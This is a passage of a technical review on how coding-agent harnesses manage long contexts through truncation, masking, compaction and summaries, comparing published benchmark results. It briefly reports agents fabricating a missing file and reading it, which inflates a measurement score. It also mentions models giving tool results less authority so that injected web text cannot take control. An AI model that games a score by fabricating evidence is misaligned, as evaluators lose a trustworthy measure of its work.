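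The log of file reads also misses real gaps. As the researchers withheld more facts, agents tried to read the missing files more often, so the log showed more activity when less information was available. Some agents made up a missing file and then read it, which produced a perfect score of 1.0 in a condition where none of the required facts existed. The score dropped to 0 once the researchers excluded files the agent had written. Imports are also a weak guide to which files are related. The payments code doesn't import the changelog, for example, and in tasks where the researchers knew every dependency, imports revealed 40% of them.

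In the 122 SWE-bench Verified attempts with usable logs, the score separated successes from failures no better than chance. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models already knew these popular repositories and had less need to read them. Alternatively, imports may not capture what a typical bug fix depends on. The result counts against the score more than against coherence debt itself, which nobody has measured on real bugs because nobody has listed the facts each one requires. But all the evidence for the account therefore comes from tasks the researchers constructed, and six of the seven main ones resemble migrations.

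### When two available facts disagree

Coherence debt counts a fact as present or missing, but a repository can contain two conflicting versions of the same fact. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote ten coding rules in a file called STYLE.md, then made the code break either four or all ten of them. For example, the rules required whole cents for money, but the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. In all 39 trials, agents followed the written rules wherever the code conflicted with them.

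To test whether the agents simply preferred the better practice, some trials reversed the roles, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code used the better one. The agents still followed the standard.

A further comparison, with ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions in total, measured the harm from an outdated standard. Agents chose the better practice 100% of the time when the standard matched the good code, 33% of the time when they had no standard and only the code to learn from, and 0% of the time when the standard required the worse practice. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team is better off deleting an out-of-date convention file than keeping it.

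Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found nearly the same behaviour in 40 small Python projects, where 90.1% of agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file over the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Makers train models to give tool results less authority than instructions, so that malicious text in a web page can't take control. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code priority, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

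That fix is useful, but it doesn't prove the explanation. In the comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, the tasks included an instruction to reread STYLE.md, so its text presumably arrived as a tool result too, yet it still performed better. Telling an agent to consult a document may give the document enough authority, however it reaches the model.

The advice to delete stale files also has limits, because correcting an outdated line can work better than deleting it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects, each naming a path that had since moved, and ran 732 bug-fixing trials. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when it was in a test command, 55 of 80 when it was in a procedure, and none of 84 when the task didn't require the path. They fixed the bug in nearly every run regardless. Correcting the line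 eliminated use of the old path. When the line was deleted instead, agents still used the old path in 21 of 160 runs across the test-command and procedure cases, because some guessed the old location.

An outdated path does less damage than an outdated convention because the agent tries the path, finds nothing there and searches for the new one, whereas an outdated unit gives no error for the agent to notice. This recovery can still fail. In 19 of 40 runs with the stale test command, Claude Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests, and the harness didn't flag the command as a failure.

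### Distance, length and context rot

At step 140, the changelog entry is more than 300,000 tokens back, so it matters whether a fact becomes less useful the farther back it is. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by putting a fact in the prompt, followed by filler and then an instruction that depended on the fact. Claude Sonnet, with tools, solved all 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters, but none when the fact was missing. Two open models without tools were also perfect at every distance, up to 200,000 characters.

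This is compatible with the evidence for context rot, because 128,000 characters is only about 32,000 tokens, the shortest prompt length in LongCodeBench. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simple recall, with accuracy of 98% to 100% at 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Losses appeared at 256,000 tokens, far more than the distance test covered. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 85% and 97% at that length, depending on the format of the text.

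Its tasks were also easy, and usable context is often shorter for harder ones. *LongCodeU*, a 2025 benchmark in Jarmak's review, found that performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens on tasks that required understanding long code. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on maths, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question. In those older models, the harm came from the total amount of text rather than the distance between the evidence and the question, so both sets of results can be right.

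Mohammadi and colleagues ran a longer test that is closer to a real session. They stated sixteen coding rules once, then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule throughout without rereading them, as the context grew to about 140,000 tokens. This is some evidence that an agent would keep obeying the ban on the folder, but by step 140 the migration has accumulated more than twice as many tokens.

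The kind of clutter may also matter. When Mohammadi and colleagues put irrelevant text in separate documents, which an agent could skip, Claude completed a Pydantic migration in two of three runs and Codex in three of three. When they put irrelevant code inside the files that needed editing, Claude succeeded in one of six runs and Codex in two of six. Dividing a closely connected migration among subagents, each with its own window, also seemed to hurt. Codex succeeded in two of six runs with subagents and three of three as a single agent, but it completed independent fixes every time under both arrangements. The researchers regard these tests as exploratory, and with so few runs, one or two different outcomes could erase the differences.

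The researchers either supplied a fact and left it in place or withheld it from the start, so none of their experiments showed an agent losing a fact partway through a job. An agent that loses the changelog at step 74 is in a somewhat better position than one that never had it, because it has already converted other files and could learn the new unit from them. It could also reopen the changelog if something reminded it to.

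## Dropping old tool output

At step 74 of the payments migration, a 200,000-token window is full and the harness has to remove something. The simplest remedies delete part of the history and leave the rest word for word, so no model has to write a summary. Harnesses delete in four main ways:

- Truncation drops the oldest steps entirely. A harness that does this at every step keeps a sliding window of recent work.
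- Observation masking replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls.
- Line pruning removes irrelevant lines from an observation, often before the model sees it.
- Deduplication removes repeated or outdated copies of the same file.

Truncation is the riskiest method for the migration. The window holds only the last 74 steps, so by step 140 the harness has dropped both the changelog and the user's ban on changing one folder. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that truncation in general removes content by age instead of relevance, so early constraints are lost while they still apply, and the agent gets no signal that it is contradicting them.

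Deleting old text can also make an agent more accurate. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) found that an agent did better on an expense-reporting task with only its last five tool calls than with its full history, probably because the early results described forms that later steps had changed. Coding agents have the same problem, since every edit makes earlier copies of the file in the context outdated.

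### How masking works

Observation masking has one main setting, the window *M*, which is the number of recent observations to keep. When the model is about to take step *t*, the harness treats the observation from an earlier step *i* as follows:

- if *i* ≥ *t* − *M*, it keeps the observation in full
- if *i* < *t* − *M*, it substitutes a placeholder, such as a note that it has omitted eight lines

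With *M* = 10, and ignoring the few tokens in each placeholder, the migration's context after 140 steps is

15,000 + 400 × 140 + 2,100 × 10 = 92,000 tokens,

compared with 365,000 for the full history. It still grows by 400 tokens a step, because the reasoning and tool calls stay. A 200,000-token window now fills after 410 steps instead of 74, so masking postpones overflow without preventing it.

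The user's ban stays in the context because it isn't an observation. The changelog is dropped at step 23, long before the window is full and 117 steps before the agent needs it for the timeout. At step 140, the context still shows that version 2 counts timeouts in seconds only if the agent wrote that in its reasoning. A note that it had read the changelog and would start on the first file doesn't preserve that fact.

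### Masking against summaries

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) published the best-known test of masking in *The Complexity Trap*. In their preliminary runs, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step, which suggested that deleting them might work as well as the more elaborate summaries many agents use. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 steps.

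Each of five model configurations ran under three conditions: full history, masking at *M* = 10, and summaries. In the summary runs, a model condensed 21 steps at a time, and the harness kept the latest ten unchanged.

| Model | Resolved: full history | Resolved: masking | Resolved: summaries | Cost per problem: full / masking / summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 / $0.55 / $0.50 |
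| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 / $0.46 / $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 / $0.61 / $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 / $0.18 / $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 / $0.24 / $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations. In the other, Qwen3-32B with thinking, half the runs ended within 15 steps, so there was little to mask. The resolve rate with masking was within two points of the rate with summaries in the first four rows, and five points higher in the last.

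Gemini with thinking was the exception. Its resolve rate fell 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, the only statistically significant changes in resolve rate in the experiment. The loss from masking only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04), and one such result among ten comparisons could be luck, but the loss from summaries is too large for that. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods save money without significantly reducing performance, but performance did fall significantly in this configuration. The other results don't prove that masking is harmless. For Qwen3-Coder, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.4.

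Summaries cost more than masking in most configurations, partly because writing them took up to 7% of the bill and partly because the agents worked for longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking, and Qwen3-Coder's runs were 13% longer with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they had the summarising model add criticism of the agent's progress, the runs got even longer and the agent did not solve more problems.

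The right window depends on the harness. *M* = 10 worked best in SWE-agent, but performance fell drastically with the same value in OpenHands, another open-source agent. Masking there needed *M* = 58 to match summaries on a sample of 50 problems, possibly because OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, while SWE-agent removes them, so ten steps of OpenHands history contain less useful work. Model strength matters too. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which tested windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, argues that shortening the context can hurt a weak model by removing information it needs.

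Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the two methods, masking from the start and summarising only after 43 steps. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. With the original setting of 21 steps, the combination cost more, partly because the two methods kept disrupting the prompt cache.

### When masking costs more than it saves

Masking changes old text, so it loses some of the discount from prompt caching. The savings above could therefore be overstated, depending on how the researchers counted cached tokens. Google's service reported the Gemini costs, so they should include any cache discount, and masking still cut them by 56% and 57%. For the Qwen models, the researchers multiplied token counts by list prices. The list price for Qwen3-32B had no cache discount, which they acknowledge inflates that model's costs.

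The saving could disappear at late-2026 prices. When the harness masks at every step, it changes text ten steps back, and the provider has to reprocess everything after it. For the migration, that is about 25,000 tokens per call instead of 2,500. The table gives the input cost of all 140 calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, assuming a million-token window and a cache that never expires.

| Method | Total input read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
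|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 26.4 million | $211 | $14 |
| Masking at every step, *M* = 10 | 8.8 million | $71 | $35 |
| Masking once every ten steps | 10.0 million | $80 | $11 |

Masking at every step means the agent reads a third as much text, but the job costs two and a half times as much. For a job of this length, masking at every step saves money only if a new token costs less than about seven times as much as a cached one, and on Astra it costs 25 times as much.

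Harnesses avoid the problem by deleting in batches, as in the last row. The context then grows to about 111,000 tokens before each round of masking, but most calls leave the earlier text untouched. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found such a setting, called polling, in SWE-agent. It updates the masked portion only once every several steps. Another agent, OpenCode, replaces outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens with markers, and only then asks for a summary.

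### CliffCompaction

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, delete in much bigger batches. Their harness leaves the history alone until it reaches a set limit, then cuts nearly everything at once. It keeps the system prompt, the first user message and the last few steps in full. From older steps it keeps:

- tool results of up to 500 characters, dropping longer ones
- up to 150 characters of each tool call, usually enough to show the command or file path
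- the first 300 characters of the agent's reasoning

At the next cut, the harness deletes the shortened text left from the previous cut and shortens only the steps taken since. It never shortens the same text twice, so errors can't build up as they can when a model summarises its own summaries. But a fact disappears within two cuts unless the agent has repeated it. This includes any instruction the user gives partway through, such as the ban at step 5.

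Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With the Kimi model, they also tried the test harness's own summarization at the same limits.

| Context limit | Kimi K2.6, CliffCompaction | Kimi K2.6, summaries | GLM 5.1, CliffCompaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 59.2%, $0.40 | – | 49.8%, $0.54 |
| 32K | 61.4%, $0.24 | 58.4%, $0.24 | 53.2%, $0.34 |
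| 16K | 61.4%, $0.19 | 55.5%, $0.26 | 54.3%, $0.27 |
| 8K | 50.0%, $0.25 | 43.0%, $0.60 | 44.9%, $0.19 |

The "full history" row has no compaction of either kind. At 16,000 tokens, CliffCompaction halved the cost of both models without lowering their success rates. The apparent gains in success rate over full history are small compared with the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. At 8,000 tokens, both models clearly did worse.

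These costs assume perfect caching, but the providers' bills showed similar savings at 16,000 tokens, 53% for Kimi and 55% for GLM. For GLM, cutting the history saved $0.34 per task on cached reads but added $0.06 for reprocessing text and taking extra steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are shorter, Kimi at 16,000 tokens saved only two cents per problem and solved 71.9% of problems instead of 73.9%.

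The method also did well in longer runs, though it only slightly outperformed summaries. In KernelBench, an agent had 400 steps to speed up a program for a graphics processor. CliffCompaction averaged a speedup of 3.58 times at $8.32 a problem, compared with 3.47 times at $8.10 for summaries. A sliding window averaged only 2.86 times, and it cost $21.52 a problem because it changed the start of the prompt at almost every step. KernelBench suits deletion because the agent's best program so far is always on disk, and the agent can test a new program without remembering much about the old ones.

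### Keeping one current copy of each file

Much of an agent's history can be copies of files it has already read. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads were of files it had opened before. Each read added another full copy, and the old copies stayed in the history even after an edit made them outdated. Agents sometimes tried to replace text that was no longer in the file, then had to work out why the edit had failed.

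CORVUS prevents the copies from accumulating. When the agent opens a file, the harness adds the file's name to a list and puts only a short marker in the history. Before each call to the model, the harness reads every listed file from disk and places the current contents at the end of the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tested CORVUS with four models on 573 tasks from two benchmarks. It cut input by 9% to 50%. Input fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.67 million to 0.83 million tokens per task on one benchmark, where its steps also fell from 45 to 28. Success rates changed by −1.2 to +1.4 points. Adding CORVUS to an agent that already masked old observations cut input by a further 42%.

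The dollar savings, up to 50%, are less certain. The published costs equal the token counts multiplied by a flat price, so they appear to leave out cache discounts. Because the file contents come after a history that grows at every step, the provider has to process them again on each call. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits caching.

CORVUS would help with the timeout, but the changelog would still be in the prompt at step 140 because the agent can't take a file off the list. The list averaged fewer than eight files in these tests, but in a migration that touches a hundred files, the agent would need a way to remove them.

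### Deleting finished work first

Masking and truncation remove tool output based on its age. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes Context Window Lifecycle, which also takes into account what each part of the history was for. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action as it goes. When it starts an action, it lists the explorations the action depends on. When it finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned.

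Once the context exceeds a budget, the harness follows a fixed rule and deletes the oldest finished action first, since its edits are already on disk. It deletes an exploration only after deleting every action that depended on it, and it keeps the exploration's description. It removes bulky search results before file contents and command output, and stops as soon as the context fits the budget. It never deletes the user's messages.

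To test this, Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 do all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks one after another in a single session, with a budget of 80,000 tokens. The session processed more than 80 million tokens. Over five runs the agent solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, against 68.40% when each task had a fresh session.

That is good evidence that an agent can work for a very long time without being hindered by material from old tasks, but only weak evidence that the rule keeps the right facts, because the tasks were independent and the agent could solve each one after forgetting the others. The only evidence on related tasks is a small case study with one run per method on each of three repositories. On the Linux kernel, the agent using summaries had to look up details of its own earlier work again, while the agent using Context Window Lifecycle still had them. The Context Window Lifecycle agent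 later got stuck configuring an emulator and needed help from a person.

The dependency rule is also based only on past edits. It protects the changelog while the history still contains edits that used it. The timeout edit hasn't happened yet, so it can't be listed as depending on the changelog, and by step 140 the harness may have deleted the earlier edits and then the changelog. The agent would then have only its own description, which might not mention seconds.

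### Pruning lines before they enter the window

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shortens tool output before it reaches the agent. When the agent reads or searches a file, it can attach a question such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model (0.6 billion parameters) scores each line for relevance to the question, and the harness passes on only the lines that score above a threshold. If the agent asks no question, it gets the full text. This kind of pruning doesn't disrupt the prompt cache because the history never changes afterwards.

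On SWE-bench Verified, pruning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's token use by 23% and GLM 4.6's by 38%. Claude solved 360 of the 500 problems with pruning and 353 without, and GLM solved 283 and 277, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Keeping or removing whole lines seems to work better than removing individual tokens, which can leave broken code. In a comparison on 50 problems, the agent solved 64% with SWE-Pruner, which works on whole lines, 62% with no pruning, and 54% with a method that removes individual tokens.

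The weakness is that the agent has to identify what it needs before it sees the output. If it opens the changelog at step 12 to find which functions were renamed, the line about timeouts is irrelevant to that question, and the pruner may remove the line before the agent sees it.

### What rereading can repair

Agents often reread files. Nguyen and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7, with full history, reopened files about 11 times per problem on SWE-bench Verified. CliffCompaction added five rereads per problem, while summaries added only about two. The researchers think agents notice when a result has been deleted and return to the source, whereas they may mistake an incomplete summary for a complete one. That is plausible, but the two methods' resolve rates were only a point apart, so the extra rereading made little difference to the outcome on this benchmark.

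When Semenov and Dorofeev lowered their budget to about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up and costs fell, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-exploring the same code.

Dropping old tool output works best for text that is still on disk. A test log is harder to recover, because rerunning the tests shows how the code behaves now, not how it behaved before later edits. A record of a failed attempt may exist nowhere else. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that deletes a failure from the context window only if a separate log has recorded it, because otherwise the approach would look untried. User instructions aren't stored in any file, which is a good reason never to delete them.

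Even when the changelog is on disk, nothing in the timeout file prompts the agent to reread it. A placeholder that names the changelog might be enough to remind it. It is more reliable for the agent to write down the change of unit when it first reads about it. Under masking, that note stays in the context for the rest of the job, while under CliffCompaction the agent would have to repeat it before the second cut.

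## Replacing old history with a summary

Before the harness removes the old history, a model reads it and writes a shorter account, and the agent continues from there. This gives a model one more chance to record the line about seconds, which deletion would lose unless the agent had already written it down. But the model has to choose what to keep without seeing the rest of the job, and a change of time unit looks minor while the agent is renaming functions.

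### How a round of summarising works

Most products follow much the same procedure. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe it in terms of four pieces of text. *P* is the fixed prompt, meaning the system prompt and the original task. *M* is the summary from the previous round, if there was one. *H* is the history since then, and *R* is the most recent exchange. A model reads all four and writes a new summary, *M*′, and the agent continues from

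*P* + *M*′ + *R*.

The harness keeps *P* and *R* word for word and drops *H*. At the next round, the model works from *M*′ and never sees *H* again, so anything the first summary omitted is lost unless the agent finds it again.

A round of summarising starts somewhat below the token limit, because the request for a summary has to fit in the window along with the history. Codex caps this threshold at 90% of the window. With a window of 256,000 tokens, it summarises at 230,400 even if the user set the threshold to 250,000. OpenAI added the cap after too many rounds failed because the history had already overflowed, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026).

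Claude Code starts summarizing when a 200,000-token window is about 83% full or a million-token window is about 97% full, according to *Context Compaction*, a study of its leaked source code. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026) puts the second threshold at about 967,000 tokens. Both thresholds leave a little over 30,000 tokens free, so the reserve seems to be fixed.

Users can also choose a lower threshold. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, reports that on December 5, after an update, Claude Code offered to make 400,000 tokens the default. Anthropic documents the command for setting the threshold, but the 400,000 figure comes from users' reports. Spletzer welcomes a 400,000-token threshold as a guardrail but tries to stay under 200,000.

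The choice of threshold matters a great deal for the payments migration, which adds 2,500 tokens a step.

| Threshold | Tokens | Step of the first summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, 200,000-token window | about 167,000 | 61 |
| Codex, 256,000-token window | 230,400 | 87 |
| Claude Code, 400,000 option | 400,000 | 154 |
| Claude Code, million-token window | about 967,000 | 381 |

With either of the last two, the agent reaches the timeout at step 140 with the changelog still in its context.

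Claude Code can also summarise a conversation when the user leaves it idle. Anthropic (2026) lists this feature among its October 30 changes, for conversations of more than 200,000 tokens in VS Code and the desktop app. If the prompt cache has expired by the time the user returns, Claude Code uses the summary to avoid reprocessing the whole history at full price.

#### What the model has to write

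Min and Chen collected 29 summary prompts from the official repositories of widely used agent systems, and 21 of them require decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. Codex CLI's summary must cover what remains to be done, and Gemini CLI's must include the current plan and "the IMMEDIATE next step". Claude Code's must have nine sections, and a user who starts the summarization manually can add a focus, such as a particular bug.

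The model that writes the summary also plans the next stretch of work. The summary therefore contains both plans and recorded facts, and the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

#### How the agent gets going again

After Claude Code summarises the history, it restores some material from disk. According to Anthropic's *context window* page, it rereads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path. Claude Code also reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session, including the main instruction file.

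OpenAI can summarise a conversation on its own servers. Its developer guide, *Compaction*, illustrates this with a long coding task on a Codex model. When the conversation crosses a threshold, the server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward, and the harness includes that item in later requests. The new context can also include some of the old items unchanged. The encrypted item isn't meant for people to read, so a developer can't check whether it preserves an earlier instruction, such as a ban on using a folder.

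Google's Gemini CLI takes a different precaution and has the model check its own summary before the harness uses it.

For the migration, suppose Claude Code has a 200,000-token window and each summary is a tenth as long as the history it replaces. The first summary, at step 61, replaces about 152,500 tokens of history with about 15,000. With the fixed prompt and five reread files, the new context starts at roughly 55,000 tokens and reaches the threshold again at step 106. Both summaries must therefore include the line about seconds for it to still be in context at step 140. Rereading files probably won't help, because the agent never modified the changelog and has edited many other files by step 61.

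### Can an agent finish the job from a summary?

Summaries and masking produced similar resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, but those runs don't show how a single summary affects an agent partway through a task. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on 200 tasks: 79 web-research questions, 96 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 25 office tasks from an internal benchmark. A fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8 for the coding and web tasks, had solved each task in three out of three attempts.

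The researchers took one successful run of each task and cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised everything up to the cut in 10% of the original characters, except the system prompt and the task, which were kept word for word. The agent resumed from the summary, with its files as they had been at the cut, and could take only as many actions as the original run had needed after the cut.

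Chen and colleagues kept the summaries close to a target length so that no model could gain an advantage by writing more. They had each model shorten and revise its summary repeatedly, often five to ten times, and 87% of the results came within 3% of the target.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It finished the most, 68.5%, with summaries written by Claude Opus 5, followed by 65.5% with those by Gemini 3.8 Flash. It finished the fewest, 46.0%, with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The order is less certain for coding alone, where the scores ranged from 66.7% to 81.2% and even the best and worst models' confidence intervals overlapped.

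The timing of the cut had opposite effects on different kinds of task. These are averages over the twelve models.

| Tasks | Average history before the cut | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web research | 8,200 to 29,300 tokens | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding | 2,300 to 5,500 tokens | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Office work | 41,200 to 90,000 tokens | 27.1% | 41.7% | 26.0% |

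In coding, success rose with later cuts, and all twelve models did best at the latest one, even though a later cut gives the model more history to condense, which should make its job harder.

#### Why coding survives a late cut

A coding agent stores much of its progress in the repository. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues ran the coding tasks again with no history and no summary, giving the agent either the repository as it stood at the cut or the unedited original. The limits on further actions stayed the same.

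| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original repository only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Repository as it stood at the cut | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| The same repository and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

The summary didn't improve the success rate at the early cut, but it added about 14 points at the later cuts, where the saved edits alone had already raised the rate by 23 and 56 points. By the last cut, 88% of the agents had edited at least one file, up from 30% at the first. Across all the cuts, the agent succeeded in 86.9% of cases where it had already made an edit and in 53.0% where it hadn't. Many of the late cases needed little more work, and 41% of the successful ones ended within two actions.

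Web research leaves nothing on disk. After the late cut, the agent finished 7.4% of web research tasks without a summary and 34.6% with one.

The timeout example is more like web research. The repository records every edit the agent has made, but not that the remaining files need the timeout in seconds.

#### How far to trust the scores

The agents had very few actions to spare, because Chen and colleagues based the limit on one successful run, and a second attempt at the same bug can easily take a few more steps. In 92% of the coding failures, the agent ran out of actions. The results therefore don't show that summarising destroys 43% of an agent's ability to finish its work.

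The study's control test suggests how much this matters. The agent had the original repository and three quarters of the earlier run's actions, with no summary to mislead it, yet it solved just 48.5% of the bugs that it had previously solved in all three attempts.

Chen and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, with an agent that keeps its full history and works under the same limit. Their 100% baseline comes from the earlier screening runs, so comparing against it doesn't separate the effect of summarising from the effect of the limit. Comparisons between conditions that share the limit are safer, including the 14-point gain from giving the agent a summary as well as the repository. But each of those conditions had only 31 or 32 tasks, so the gain amounts to between four and five tasks.

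The scores may also be noisier than they seem, because they may not be averages over three attempts, as Chen and colleagues describe them. Averaging three attempts should often give a fractional number of solved tasks, but for eleven of the twelve models, every score corresponds to a whole number.

The coding histories were also very short. A complete run averaged 8,800 tokens, and the early cuts left room for a summary of about 230 tokens, roughly one paragraph. At the same ratio, Claude Code would have around 15,000 tokens for a summary at step 61, which is plenty of room to include the line about seconds if the model identifies it as important. The agents did worst on the office tasks, whose histories were closer in size to those that products summarise, but there were only 25 of these tasks. Within each kind of task, longer histories were no harder to summarise than shorter ones.

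Summaries sometimes helped. In one web-research task, the agent had searched for 145 rounds without finding a candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary picked out an article from the search results that the agent had never opened. A new run continuing from that summary confirmed the answer in three actions, while the original run had needed another 49. Most of the other summaries missed the article, but even those usually led to a quicker solution than the original history did.

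### Missing facts and false ones

To find out what had gone wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and look for each item in the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, left out 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments by hand.

When a summary omits an important fact, the agent usually wastes time. Failed runs with such an omission were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than other failed runs. In 95% of the failed runs with an omission, the agent tried to reconstruct what it had lost, often until it ran out of actions.

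A distorted item in a summary can mislead the agent. Models sometimes turned a guess into a settled conclusion, an error that appeared in 56.7% of the runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. When a summary had changed a goal or a constraint, the agent was about 10 percentage points more likely to act on something it hadn't verified.

These are correlations among failed runs only. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same errors appeared in successful runs, so the figures can't establish how much each kind of error contributed to failure.

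In the migration, an omission such as losing the line about seconds wouldn't slow the agent down, because the agent wouldn't notice it. A distortion could be harder to correct, because a summary that wrongly listed the timeouts as already converted would give the agent a reason not to check them.

### Errors over several rounds

Min and Chen examined whether mistakes accumulate when a model summarises its own summaries. They studied 667 summaries that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, wrote during tasks that involve operating simulated apps. They divided the summaries into 26,881 entries and used Jev, a small model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, to estimate whether each entry was supported, meaning that it came from a tool's output or the previous summary.

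| Section of the summary | Entries with no source |
|---|---:|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos were still there one summary later, and 5.3% were there three summaries later. They therefore didn't accumulate, but each new summary still contained about four because the model kept inventing new ones.

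Omissions work differently, because once a summary drops a fact, the agent can recover it only through its own work. These losses compound from round to round, as errors do from step to step. At the 69.1% retention rate that Chen and colleagues measured in CompAct-Bench, a fact would survive the migration's two rounds 48% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because a fact that survives the first summary is probably easier to keep in the second, where it has less text around it.

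An entry without a source isn't necessarily wrong. Min and Chen found that 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. Jev also missed many genuine sources, so the percentages in the table are upper limits. Still, most of the failures that the researchers analysed involved unsupported entries. In 29 of the 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three entries contradicted a tool output.

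In one failed task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

### Checking the summary before using it

Training models to write better summaries is one possible remedy. Two systems from 2026 leave the model unchanged and check its work.

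#### Comparing it with the agent's next steps

In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from its full history while a second copy of the model writes the summary. A coding agent completes 3.7 more steps on average in that time. A judge model then uses those steps to check that the summary contains the facts the agent has just used and would lead to the same plan. If the judge rejects the summary, the harness repairs the particular fault before using the summary. On coding tasks, the judge rejected between 5.4% and 8.5% of summaries.

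They tested Slipstream on SWE-bench Verified with two small open models, triggering a summary each time the context reached the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Bugs fixed, ordinary summaries | Bugs fixed, Slipstream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,000 tokens | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6,000 tokens | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8,000 tokens | 20.4% | 29.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4,000 tokens | 29.6% | 35.8% |
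| Seed-OSS-36B | 6,000 tokens | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 8,000 tokens | 38.0% | 40.6% |

The improvement comes from the judge. With the overlap but no check on the summaries, Qwen fixed about as many bugs as it did with ordinary summaries. Most of the gain remained with smaller judge models. The overlap saves time because the agent no longer has to wait for a summary. Across the coding and web-research tests, Slipstream finished 11% to 40% sooner.

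The method relies on errors showing up quickly. In the coding runs, 60% of errors first affected the agent's behaviour one step after the summary, and 88% did so within three. But these were short tasks with very frequent summaries, so an error had little chance to appear much later. In the migration, the judge would compare the first summary with roughly steps 62 to 65. The agent doesn't need the unit until step 140, so those steps wouldn't reveal that the summary had left it out.

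#### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, deletes the unsupported entries. After the model writes a summary, the harness splits it into entries and retrieves the tool outputs that seem relevant to each one. Jev then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The harness removes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats this every round because the model writes new unsupported entries each time.

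The tests used AppWorld, which has simulated apps, and OfficeBench, which has documents, spreadsheets and email. Neither involves code repositories. A task counts toward the score only if the agent solved it in all three runs.

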